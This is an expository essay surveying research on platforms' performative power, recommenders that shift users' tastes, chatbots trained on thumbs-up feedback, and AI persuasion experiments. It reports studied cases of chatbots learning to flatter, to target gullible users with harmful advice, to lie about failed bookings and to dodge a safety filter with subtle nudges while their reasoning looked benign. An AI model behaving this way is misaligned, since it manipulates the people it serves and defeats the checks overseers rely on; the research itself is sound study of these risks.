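Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a number for how much a firm can change the behaviour of the people who use its service. Write z(u) for the data that user u produces now, such as the hours she spends on one kind of video. Write z_f(u) for the data she would produce if the firm took action f, such as switching to a new ranking model. With N users, the firm's performative power is

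P = sup_f (1/N) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The function dist measures how far apart the two sets of data are, and E averages over random outcomes. The formula averages the expected change over all users, then takes the largest average that any action by the firm could cause. An outsider can estimate the result without knowing what the firm wants or how its algorithm works.

Suppose Ana and Ben each watch one clip an evening, either football or cookery. When their feeds are mixed, Ana picks football on 60% of evenings and Ben on 40%. If the platform fills Ana's feed with football and Ben's with cookery, Ana picks football on 90% of evenings and Ben on 10%. No feed could shift either of them by more than these 30 percentage points, so P is 0.3.

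The platform predicts how likely Ana and Ben each are to pick football. Its loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and what happens, counting football as 1 and cookery as 0. If it learns their habits and predicts 60% for Ana and 40% for Ben, its loss is 0.24. But suppose the platform fills a feed with football whenever it predicts 90%, and with cookery whenever it predicts 10%. If it predicts 90% for Ana and 10% for Ben, the feeds make both predictions accurate and the loss falls to 0.09.

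Hardt and colleagues split the loss of a new model θ into two parts:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

Here φ is the model in use until now, and R(φ, θ) is the new model's loss on the data that people produce under the old one. This first term measures learning, and the bracketed term measures steering, which is how much the loss changes when people react to the new model. For the model that predicts 90% and 10%, the first term is 0.33, which is worse than 0.24 because the predictions describe Ana and Ben's current tastes poorly. The steering term is 0.09 − 0.33 = −0.24, which more than makes up for the difference, so a platform that cares only about its final loss will prefer this model to the more accurate one.

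Their first proposition limits what a firm can gain by steering. A model that only learns from existing data has a loss at most 4LP above the lowest loss the firm could reach by any means, where L is the most the loss can change when the data change by one unit. In the example L is 1, so the limit is 1.2, while the gain from steering is only 0.15. The limit is more useful when P is small. If no feed could move Ana or Ben by more than one percentage point, the platform could gain at most 0.04 by steering. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm with little power to a seller in a competitive market, who has to accept the going price.

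A firm with a lot of power may not gain from using it, and using it may not harm anyone. Hardt and colleagues see a high P as a reason for regulators to investigate further.

### Personal feeds and rival platforms

Platforms also influence the people who make the videos. Suppose a platform recommends only videos that meet a minimum length, and two makers, whose videos now last 5 and 12 minutes, would each add up to 10 minutes to qualify. If the platform must set one minimum for both, it changes their work most by choosing 15 minutes. The first maker then adds 10 minutes and the second adds 3, an average of 6.5. With any higher minimum, the first maker gives up. But if the platform can set separate minimums of 15 and 22 minutes, both makers add 10. Personalisation raises P from 6.5 to 10 because the platform can push each maker to their limit.

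P is lower when people have alternatives. If another site offers most of the same benefit, a recommendation here might be worth only 2 extra minutes to each maker, so P can't exceed 2. Hardt and colleagues also consider two platforms that are perfect substitutes. People go wherever the requirement is lower, so the platforms undercut each other until neither can lower its requirement without making a loss. Neither platform then has any power, because people would leave if it made its requirement stricter.

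Real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes, since a video maker who leaves one loses her followers there. Competition can also lower P without helping the users who stay. If people like Ana and Ben divide evenly among three platforms, each platform reaches a third of them. Its power over the whole population falls from 0.3 to 0.1, but it can still move its own users by 30 percentage points. If the three platforms collude, their joint power is 0.3 again.

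### Tests that use the power they measure

Platforms constantly run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. Such a test gives a lower bound on performative power, because P is at least as large as the effect of any one action. But running the test also exercises that power, because users see a changed page, and the platform then usually keeps the version with the better score. The platform can't tell from the score alone whether that version suited people's tastes or changed their habits. In the example, filling Ana's feed with football would score better in a test that compared prediction errors.

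Even a platform that aims only to learn people's tastes has good reason to run experiments. Someone who clicks on the top result may like it best or may have seen it first, and shuffling the order at random helps distinguish the two. This requires some influence over what people see, but the changes can be small, brief and unrelated to what the platform would like them to choose, whereas steering Ana towards football requires a lasting change in one direction.

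Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, randomly rearranged search results to measure the power of search engines from the outside. They built a browser extension that reordered or hid parts of the results page, and 85 volunteers used it for five months. It recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to Google's top choice fell from 43% to 24%. Moving that result down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches that brought up a shopping box, a one-place drop and the ads and boxes together reduced its clicks by 66%.

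Moving a result changed how many clicks it got, so clicks did not depend only on stable preferences. Preferences still had some effect, because Google's top choice drew more clicks in first place than its second or third choice did when placed there. The ranking therefore reflected relevance as well as creating clicks.

The measurement has a legal use. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use the 66% figure to estimate how much of a rival's traffic Google could influence. They suppose that Google supplies 80% of the rival's search visitors, that the rival ranks in the top two for 70% of those, and that the average effect is a fifth smaller than 66%. Google could then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the rival's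 traffic. An investigator could replace the first two assumptions with real traffic data.

All of this influences the information people get. A person who clicks on a worse link because it is at the top still wants the same things as before.

### A penalty for changing what people like

Recommenders may also change tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) mainly concerns systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so these systems can increase engagement by moving users towards the easier tastes. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice, doesn't plan such shifts but can still cause them.

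Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences they knew. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users chose items by the exponential rule from the tea example. After each choice, their tastes moved towards whatever would be most satisfying given what they expected to see next, although they also gave weight to what they already liked. Similarly, someone in a town with only Italian restaurants might come to love pasta. All the users began with tastes near 130°, but the researchers deliberately made their choices more predictable around 80° and 270°, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

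They then tried to forecast how a new recommender would change these users before deploying it. They trained a neural network on histories of users' choices under older recommenders. The network estimates a user's present taste from each history, and an assumed rule of choice converts the estimate into a prediction of the next pick, which the researchers can check against the record. To make a forecast, they had the new recommender offer items to a simulated user, drew a choice from the network's prediction, added it to the history and repeated the process. The network estimated tastes almost as well as a method given an exact model of the users, even when the assumed rule of choice was somewhat wrong. The network still needs some such rule, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

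A forecast shows only that tastes will change, so the researchers also needed something to compare the change with. They used two baselines. One is the user's initial taste. The other is the taste she would have developed if a recommender had shown her items at random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The penalised system maximises

E[r(u_t) + ν₁·r(u_0) + ν₂·r(u_t^rnd)]

Each r scores the item the user chose, the first by her present taste, the second by her initial taste and the third by the taste she would have had under random recommendations. The experiments gave all three equal weight. If a user enjoys an item only because the recommender changed her taste, the item scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

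The table gives the results for systems that trained on the simulated users themselves, scored with full knowledge of their tastes.

| Choices scored by | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Taste under random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

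The long-term system without a penalty got the most immediate engagement, 7.49, but the users' choices had slightly negative value by their initial tastes. The penalty raised the long-term system's sum from 6.33 to 16.05 but cut its immediate engagement by 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree. The higher sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to maximise it.

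A real platform would have to train on the network's forecasts instead. With this training, the penalty still raised the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. The network's estimate for the unpenalised system was too high, at 7.17, but its estimates still ranked the two systems correctly.

Both systems used the same model of how tastes change. A recommender of this kind has to predict what would change people in order to avoid changing them. A programmer could make it steer people's tastes instead by deleting two terms from its objective. The testing car in the earlier experiments was just as easy to convert.

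The choice of baseline is a value judgement. If most of the videos on a platform promote crash diets, a random feed will promote them too, and the penalty will treat a growing interest in crash diets as natural. It will also penalise a recommender for introducing someone to opera, even if that person would be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines are incomplete and will penalise some harmless systems. They aim to stay close to changes that seem fairly safe, which leaves open which other changes are acceptable.

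Platforms could at least measure what happens under a random feed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which an Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomised content. Real users are still harder to model than simulated ones, because their tastes also depend on what they believe about the world. The simulations show that the penalty can work when steering is rewarded, but they don't measure how much real recommenders steer people.

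### What happens when researchers change real feeds

Field experiments can measure whether feeds change people's attitudes, and early results suggested that they don't. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one and detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of American users of X for a week in the summer of 2024. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. It moved these posts far down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer such posts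 felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale, than people with unchanged feeds, while people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both effects were statistically significant, but the warming effect could plausibly be as small as 0.15 degrees.

The same tool therefore moved people in either direction, and 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. They had agreed to take part in an experiment. Users of an ordinary platform have not, and they would be no more likely to notice such a change. People also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but this effect was gone by the final survey.

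*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a larger study, which tested five new ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. One algorithm promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, for example, and another added reliable news. Together, the algorithms reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The extension that applied the algorithms worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones, which may have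 diluted the effects.

Engagement changed little in either study. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change, while Stray and colleagues found that people spent about 0.4 minutes less per day on Facebook, 0.2 less on Reddit and 0.3 more on X. Any loss was much smaller than the 30% in the simulations, but the algorithms in these two studies changed which posts people saw and didn't try to keep their tastes close to a baseline. Neither study compared a recommender that plans over weeks with a myopic one, so neither tested the incentive that worried Carroll and colleagues.

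It is also unclear whether these experiments changed anyone's values. A person can feel two degrees warmer towards her opponents without wanting anything different from politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring values by asking people which policy issues should have priority. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It also made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans prioritize, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change.

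Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, which matches the earlier result from Meta's platforms. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. It showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some of them began to follow those accounts. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched it on. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

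If it is right, both of Carroll and colleagues' baselines start too late. A user's initial taste and the taste she would develop from random items both depend on who she is when the measurement begins, and earlier recommenders may have been influencing her for years before that. A platform that tries to learn her tastes has a similar problem. Its algorithm has influenced which accounts she follows, even though the list looks like her own statement of what she wants to see.

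## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbot companies can ask users whether they liked a reply by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under it. The clicks cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people who wanted the help, whereas paid raters often have to imagine what someone else wanted. But the reply each user is judging may have changed what she believes or wants, and the chatbot chose its words.

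### One click as evidence and target

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to leave her job and open a bakery. It can give a frank reply that points out her budget leaves out the rent, a careless reply with generic tips, or a flattering reply that calls the plan brilliant. Suppose also that 60% of users give the frank reply a thumbs-up, 30% the careless one and 75% the flattering one. Before training, the chatbot hardly ever flatters anyone, so a thumbs-up is good evidence that it gave useful advice.

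Training then makes popular replies more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised form of training in which a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(k·a). Here a is the reply's reward, in this example its approval rate, and k sets how strongly training favours replies with higher rewards.

| | Before training | Mild training (k = 8) | Strong training (k = 30) |
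|---|---|---|---|
| Frank replies | 60% | 86% | 25% |
| Careless replies | 38% | 5% | 0% |
| Flattering replies | 2% | 9% | 75% |
| Replies that get a thumbs-up | 49% | 60% | 71% |
| Thumbs-ups that go to frank replies | 74% | 86% | 21% |

Mild training mostly removes careless replies, so the chatbot learns something about what users value. Strong training also replaces frank replies with flattering ones. This is steering, since approval then rises only because users think better of their plans. Mild and strong training use the same clicks and the same formula. After strong training, a thumbs-up is evidence that the chatbot flattered the user, but a company that tracks only its approval rate will see steady improvement.

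In this example, the chatbot changes only what the woman believes about her plan. Over a longer conversation, it might also make her want a bakery more, and her thumbs-up would then be sincere.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of how far training on users' approval can change a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained by its developer to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on both, and collected new conversations.

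In the four tasks, users described a problem such as gambling and wanted encouragement, wondered whether to try something risky for the first time, asked political questions that gave away their own views, or tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling habit to take medication from work and sell it.

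Most people would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran the first task with two kinds of users. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, implying that the user either was gullible and dependent on it or made independent decisions. Only the gullible users rewarded encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice while behaving well with almost everyone else.

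Suppose harmful advice gains as much approval from a gullible user as it loses from an independent one. Giving that advice then raises the chatbot's expected approval only if the chatbot is more than 50% sure that the user is gullible. If it starts out only 2% sure, it needs evidence that is more than 49 times as likely to come from a gullible user as from an independent one.

The chatbot could also identify gullible users without a profile that described them as gullible. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of each kind of user, the researchers replaced the descriptions of gullibility with hints about a favourite colour, red for gullible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the red group even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another test, it saw no profiles and the opening messages were identical, so it could tell users apart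 only by how they responded. It still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The chatbot had learned which users would approve of harmful advice, and it used this knowledge against them. It needed no extra power to do so. A profile that helps a chatbot give a nurse advice suited to her shifts can also show that she rarely questions what it tells her. Withholding the profile would make both uses harder, but the chatbot could still learn a good deal from the conversation. A company could instead train the chatbot on ratings from paid raters it knows nothing about. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot can then exploit only the weaknesses such raters have on average, but it also learns less about what any particular user wants.

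The users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward bad advice. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many real people do, but it does show that a chatbot can learn through ordinary training to find such people if they exist. The harmful behaviour also appeared in three Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B.

### Remedies that missed the problem or moved it

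Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round. This barely reduced the harmful advice, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem because nothing in them resembled a gullible user. A chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same for flattery and toxicity as it had before training.

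They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, though no version of the filter was clearly best. On the gambling and political tasks, the chatbot still learned some harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter let through. On the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed these nudges even though its input showed that the tool had failed and its instructions classed hiding errors as deceptive.

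When the chatbot wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a company checking that reasoning for malice would usually have found none.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

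OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, made changes to memory and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

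The bakery example shows how a change of weights can do this. The flattering reply's approval rate is 0.15 higher than the frank one's. If the primary signal scores the frank reply 0.06 higher, training favours the frank reply when the thumbs signal has less than 0.4 times the primary signal's weight, and the flattering one when it has more.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it largely measured the same approval that the new signal rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong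 decision.

The company then added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as grounds to stop a launch, even when users like the model. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, try some models with volunteers first, and announce known limitations. These changes should make flattery easier to catch, but they don't settle how much weight a user's thumbs-up should get in training.

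The episode is real-world evidence that users' approval can be a bad guide, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o singled out susceptible users, as the chatbot in the simulations did.

### What users rated highly on Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Language models classified the conversations so no researcher had to read them. In a validation test, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

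The researchers define a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less in line with her values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's own values are, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion, on a scale from none to severe. They looked separately for signs that distortion had happened, such as regret. They also classified over 500,000 older conversations that users had rated, and the last two rows of the table come from these.

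| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of severe potential | Claude confirms a delusion | User relies on Claude for all moral judgements | User hands over decisions in many areas of life |
| Share with severe potential | 0.076% | 0.01–0.1% | 0.01–0.1% |
| Share with signs that it happened | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |
| Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
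| Thumbs-up rate with signs that it happened | Above average | Well below average | Well below average |

In its summary, Anthropic puts the severe rate for beliefs at roughly 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In one common pattern, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Some users later said that a message had not sounded like them and that they wished they had trusted their intuition.

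People who had come to believe something false rated their conversations highly, and most of them still believed it. People who regretted an action gave low ratings, but this is partly a result of the method, because the classifier used regret as one of its signs. The first result is more worrying for anyone who trains chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since a person who doesn't know that a chatbot has misled her can't give it a lower rating for doing so.

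These results don't prove that the distortion caused the high ratings. People who choose to rate a conversation may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The researchers therefore also tested a model that Anthropic had trained on preferences to score replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which ones the scoring model ranked highest. Users' ratings had favored disempowering conversations, but choosing the model's top-ranked replies neither increased nor reduced disempowerment much.

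### It depends on who rates

Human ratings don't always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. In one, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable, because people often preferred it when the user was right.

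When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values in five countries, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. The researchers recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction.

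*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats flattery as a feature of people's preferences. It proposes a correction to the reward, so far only in theory, and suggests relying more on explicit rules or AI supervision. But AI raters can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for "supportiveness", and the instructions penalised replies that challenged the user's position. They trained a small model on 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. With 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions.

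Personal information had a larger effect. The researchers gave 14 models messages from invented users, each written to invite flattery. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a profile doesn't have to make a chatbot much more flattering. The researchers suggest that chatbots leave profiles out when a question calls for factual correction.

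### Asking again later

A flattered user may change her mind once she sees what happens. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on ratings given after a simulated outcome. In their main example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which models have it. If she rates the conversation immediately, her rating depends on what she expects, so the chatbot can raise it by falsely saying that a television is 8K. If she first learns what she bought, that lie lowers the rating.

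A language model has to predict these outcomes, and it will sometimes be wrong. But it bases its predictions on the facts about the product and the shopper's choice, not on what the chatbot told her, so the chatbot can't gain by giving her false hopes.

In a study with 200 people, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation, and one trained on later ratings scored 3.69. Once people learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's score fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. This is strong evidence that delayed feedback can remove an incentive to mislead people about facts they will soon discover.

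However, the researchers had told each shopper what to want. A chatbot that convinced a real customer she had never needed 8K could get a good rating both times. People who bought nothing also received no new information, so this check could miss a chatbot that, like the booking assistant, learned to talk people out of good purchases. And someone who believes a conspiracy theory may never see an outcome that changes her mind.

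Evidence from real use is thinner. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their chatbot conversations, then rate 71 of them again an average of 44 hours later. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed. Trust was the only one of five measures that changed significantly, and with so few people the result could be due to chance.

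The study's software checked for related emails to determine when to ask again, and asked permission to share the participant's browsing history from the time in between. Learning what someone later thinks can therefore require knowing much more about her life, and that knowledge could also help a chatbot influence her.

Training on later ratings is difficult too. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer an optional mode that aims at outcomes such as less regret and progress towards a user's goals. But they point out that such outcomes are rare in the data and hard to trace to any one reply. If the woman's bakery is doing well after a year, the chatbot's advice may have contributed little.

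A longer delay can also reward deeper influence. A chatbot trained on next month's approval would have an incentive to change what people will want next month, like the recommender that planned ahead in Carroll and colleagues' simulations. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, but their training was unstable at that length, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Carroll and colleagues' remedy, which also counts what people wanted at the start, would weaken this incentive, but it would penalise a chatbot that helped the woman discover, for good reasons, that she didn't want a bakery.

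## Persuasion experiments that test whether knowing a person helps to move them

If learning what people value and manipulating them require the same capacity, an AI should become much more persuasive once it knows something about the person it is talking to. Researchers can test this by giving a persuader information about some people but not others.

### Nine facts and three proposals

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this with a game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants. In the game, a persuader and a target chat about three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things, such as a school's budget, its pupils' choice of meals and animal welfare, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to pick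 a particular proposal. The target knows only five and starts out preferring a different one.

If the target likes all three things, she gives a proposal a point for each one it raises and subtracts a point for each one it lowers. An effect she doesn't know about counts as zero.

| Proposal | Score on the five facts she knows | After two more facts | With all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the persuader's) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
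| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

She starts by choosing C. The persuader wins if he tells her that A gives pupils more choice and that C is bad for animals. But the other two missing facts favour B, so if he tells her everything, she picks B. A persuader who disclosed facts at random would win at most 7.5% of the time.

In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target likes and what she already knows. In the hidden condition, he has to ask or guess. If he tells her that option A offers a wide choice of meals, expecting this to persuade her, and she dislikes having a wide choice, option A will look worse to her.

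Moore and colleagues ran the game with three kinds of target. The first was a program that counts points. The second was a person playing a role with assigned values, who earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. The third was a person with their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The persuaders were people or o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025 and has since replaced with stronger ones. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

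| Target | Human, hidden | Human, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

The program answers truthfully if the persuader asks what it knows or likes, but it volunteers nothing and ignores rhetoric. When o3 had to find out the program's preferences, it did no better than chance. o3 disclosed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while human persuaders disclosed 2.5 and asked 6.1. Once the researchers gave o3 the preferences, its success rose more than tenfold, which shows that o3 could use this knowledge well against this target but was bad at getting it. This experiment is the most solid of the three, with 124 human persuaders and about 200 games for each figure in the table.

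People were easier to persuade than the program. With assigned values and the hidden condition, o3 won 51% of games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program in 2% of those games. Judged by their assigned values, people almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. Some may have told the persuader what they wanted without being asked. Others may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals were equally good for them, whereas the program always kept its earlier choice in a tie.

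The researchers excluded many games from the experiments with human targets. In the second experiment, 152 people played 413 games. The researchers dropped 47 unfinished games and 182 in which the target's first choice didn't match the assigned values, which left 184. In the third, 79 people played 422 games, and similar exclusions left 146. The 94% in the table comes from 18 games, after the researchers excluded 65 others because of the target's first choice. When they put the mismatched games back in, knowing the target's values no longer made a significant difference to o3's success. It made no significant difference with assigned values either, though with so few games a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

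These results count against a single capacity for both learning people's values and influencing them. A model that could hardly find out what the program valued still persuaded about half of the people it talked to. It did so partly by saying a lot, some of it invented. In a conversation about ocean energy, o3 told a target that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral, but the game specified only whether each proposal raised or lowered things like the health of marine ecosystems.

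### What made 77,000 people change their answers

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each participant to agree with a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

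The researchers then measured what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
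| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the training a developer adds after a model has learned from a huge body of text. A second model scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn to pick the most persuasive one. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o. The scoring model had learned from 56,283 conversations what tends to persuade people, which is different from learning what a particular person values.

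The researchers tried three ways of using information about participants. They told the chatbot a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, trained chatbots on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details, or used all of this when picking replies. None of these methods added more than 1 point to the chatbots' persuasive effect. The average gain was 0.43 points, about 5% of the 8.5 points that Hackenburg and colleagues report for conversations without personal information.

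A chatbot without a profile can still learn a good deal about someone during a conversation, so this doesn't quite compare knowing a person with knowing nothing about them. But two of the eight strategies in the study also depend on understanding the listener, and both did worse than telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could. In moral reframing, the persuader puts the case in terms of the listener's own moral values. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens sympathetically.

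The most successful instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, the later GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have caused the increase in persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real facts.

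Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive options would move people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. It would make about 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation, or one every 25 seconds, and 30% of them would be inaccurate. Persuasion is rational only if it holds up under examination, and few people can examine claims that quickly. Such a chatbot could overwhelm people's judgement while knowing almost nothing about them.

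Hackenburg and colleagues thought AI might out-persuade even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

### Six facts about an opponent

A slightly earlier experiment seemed to show that personal information matters a great deal. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before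 and after the debate.

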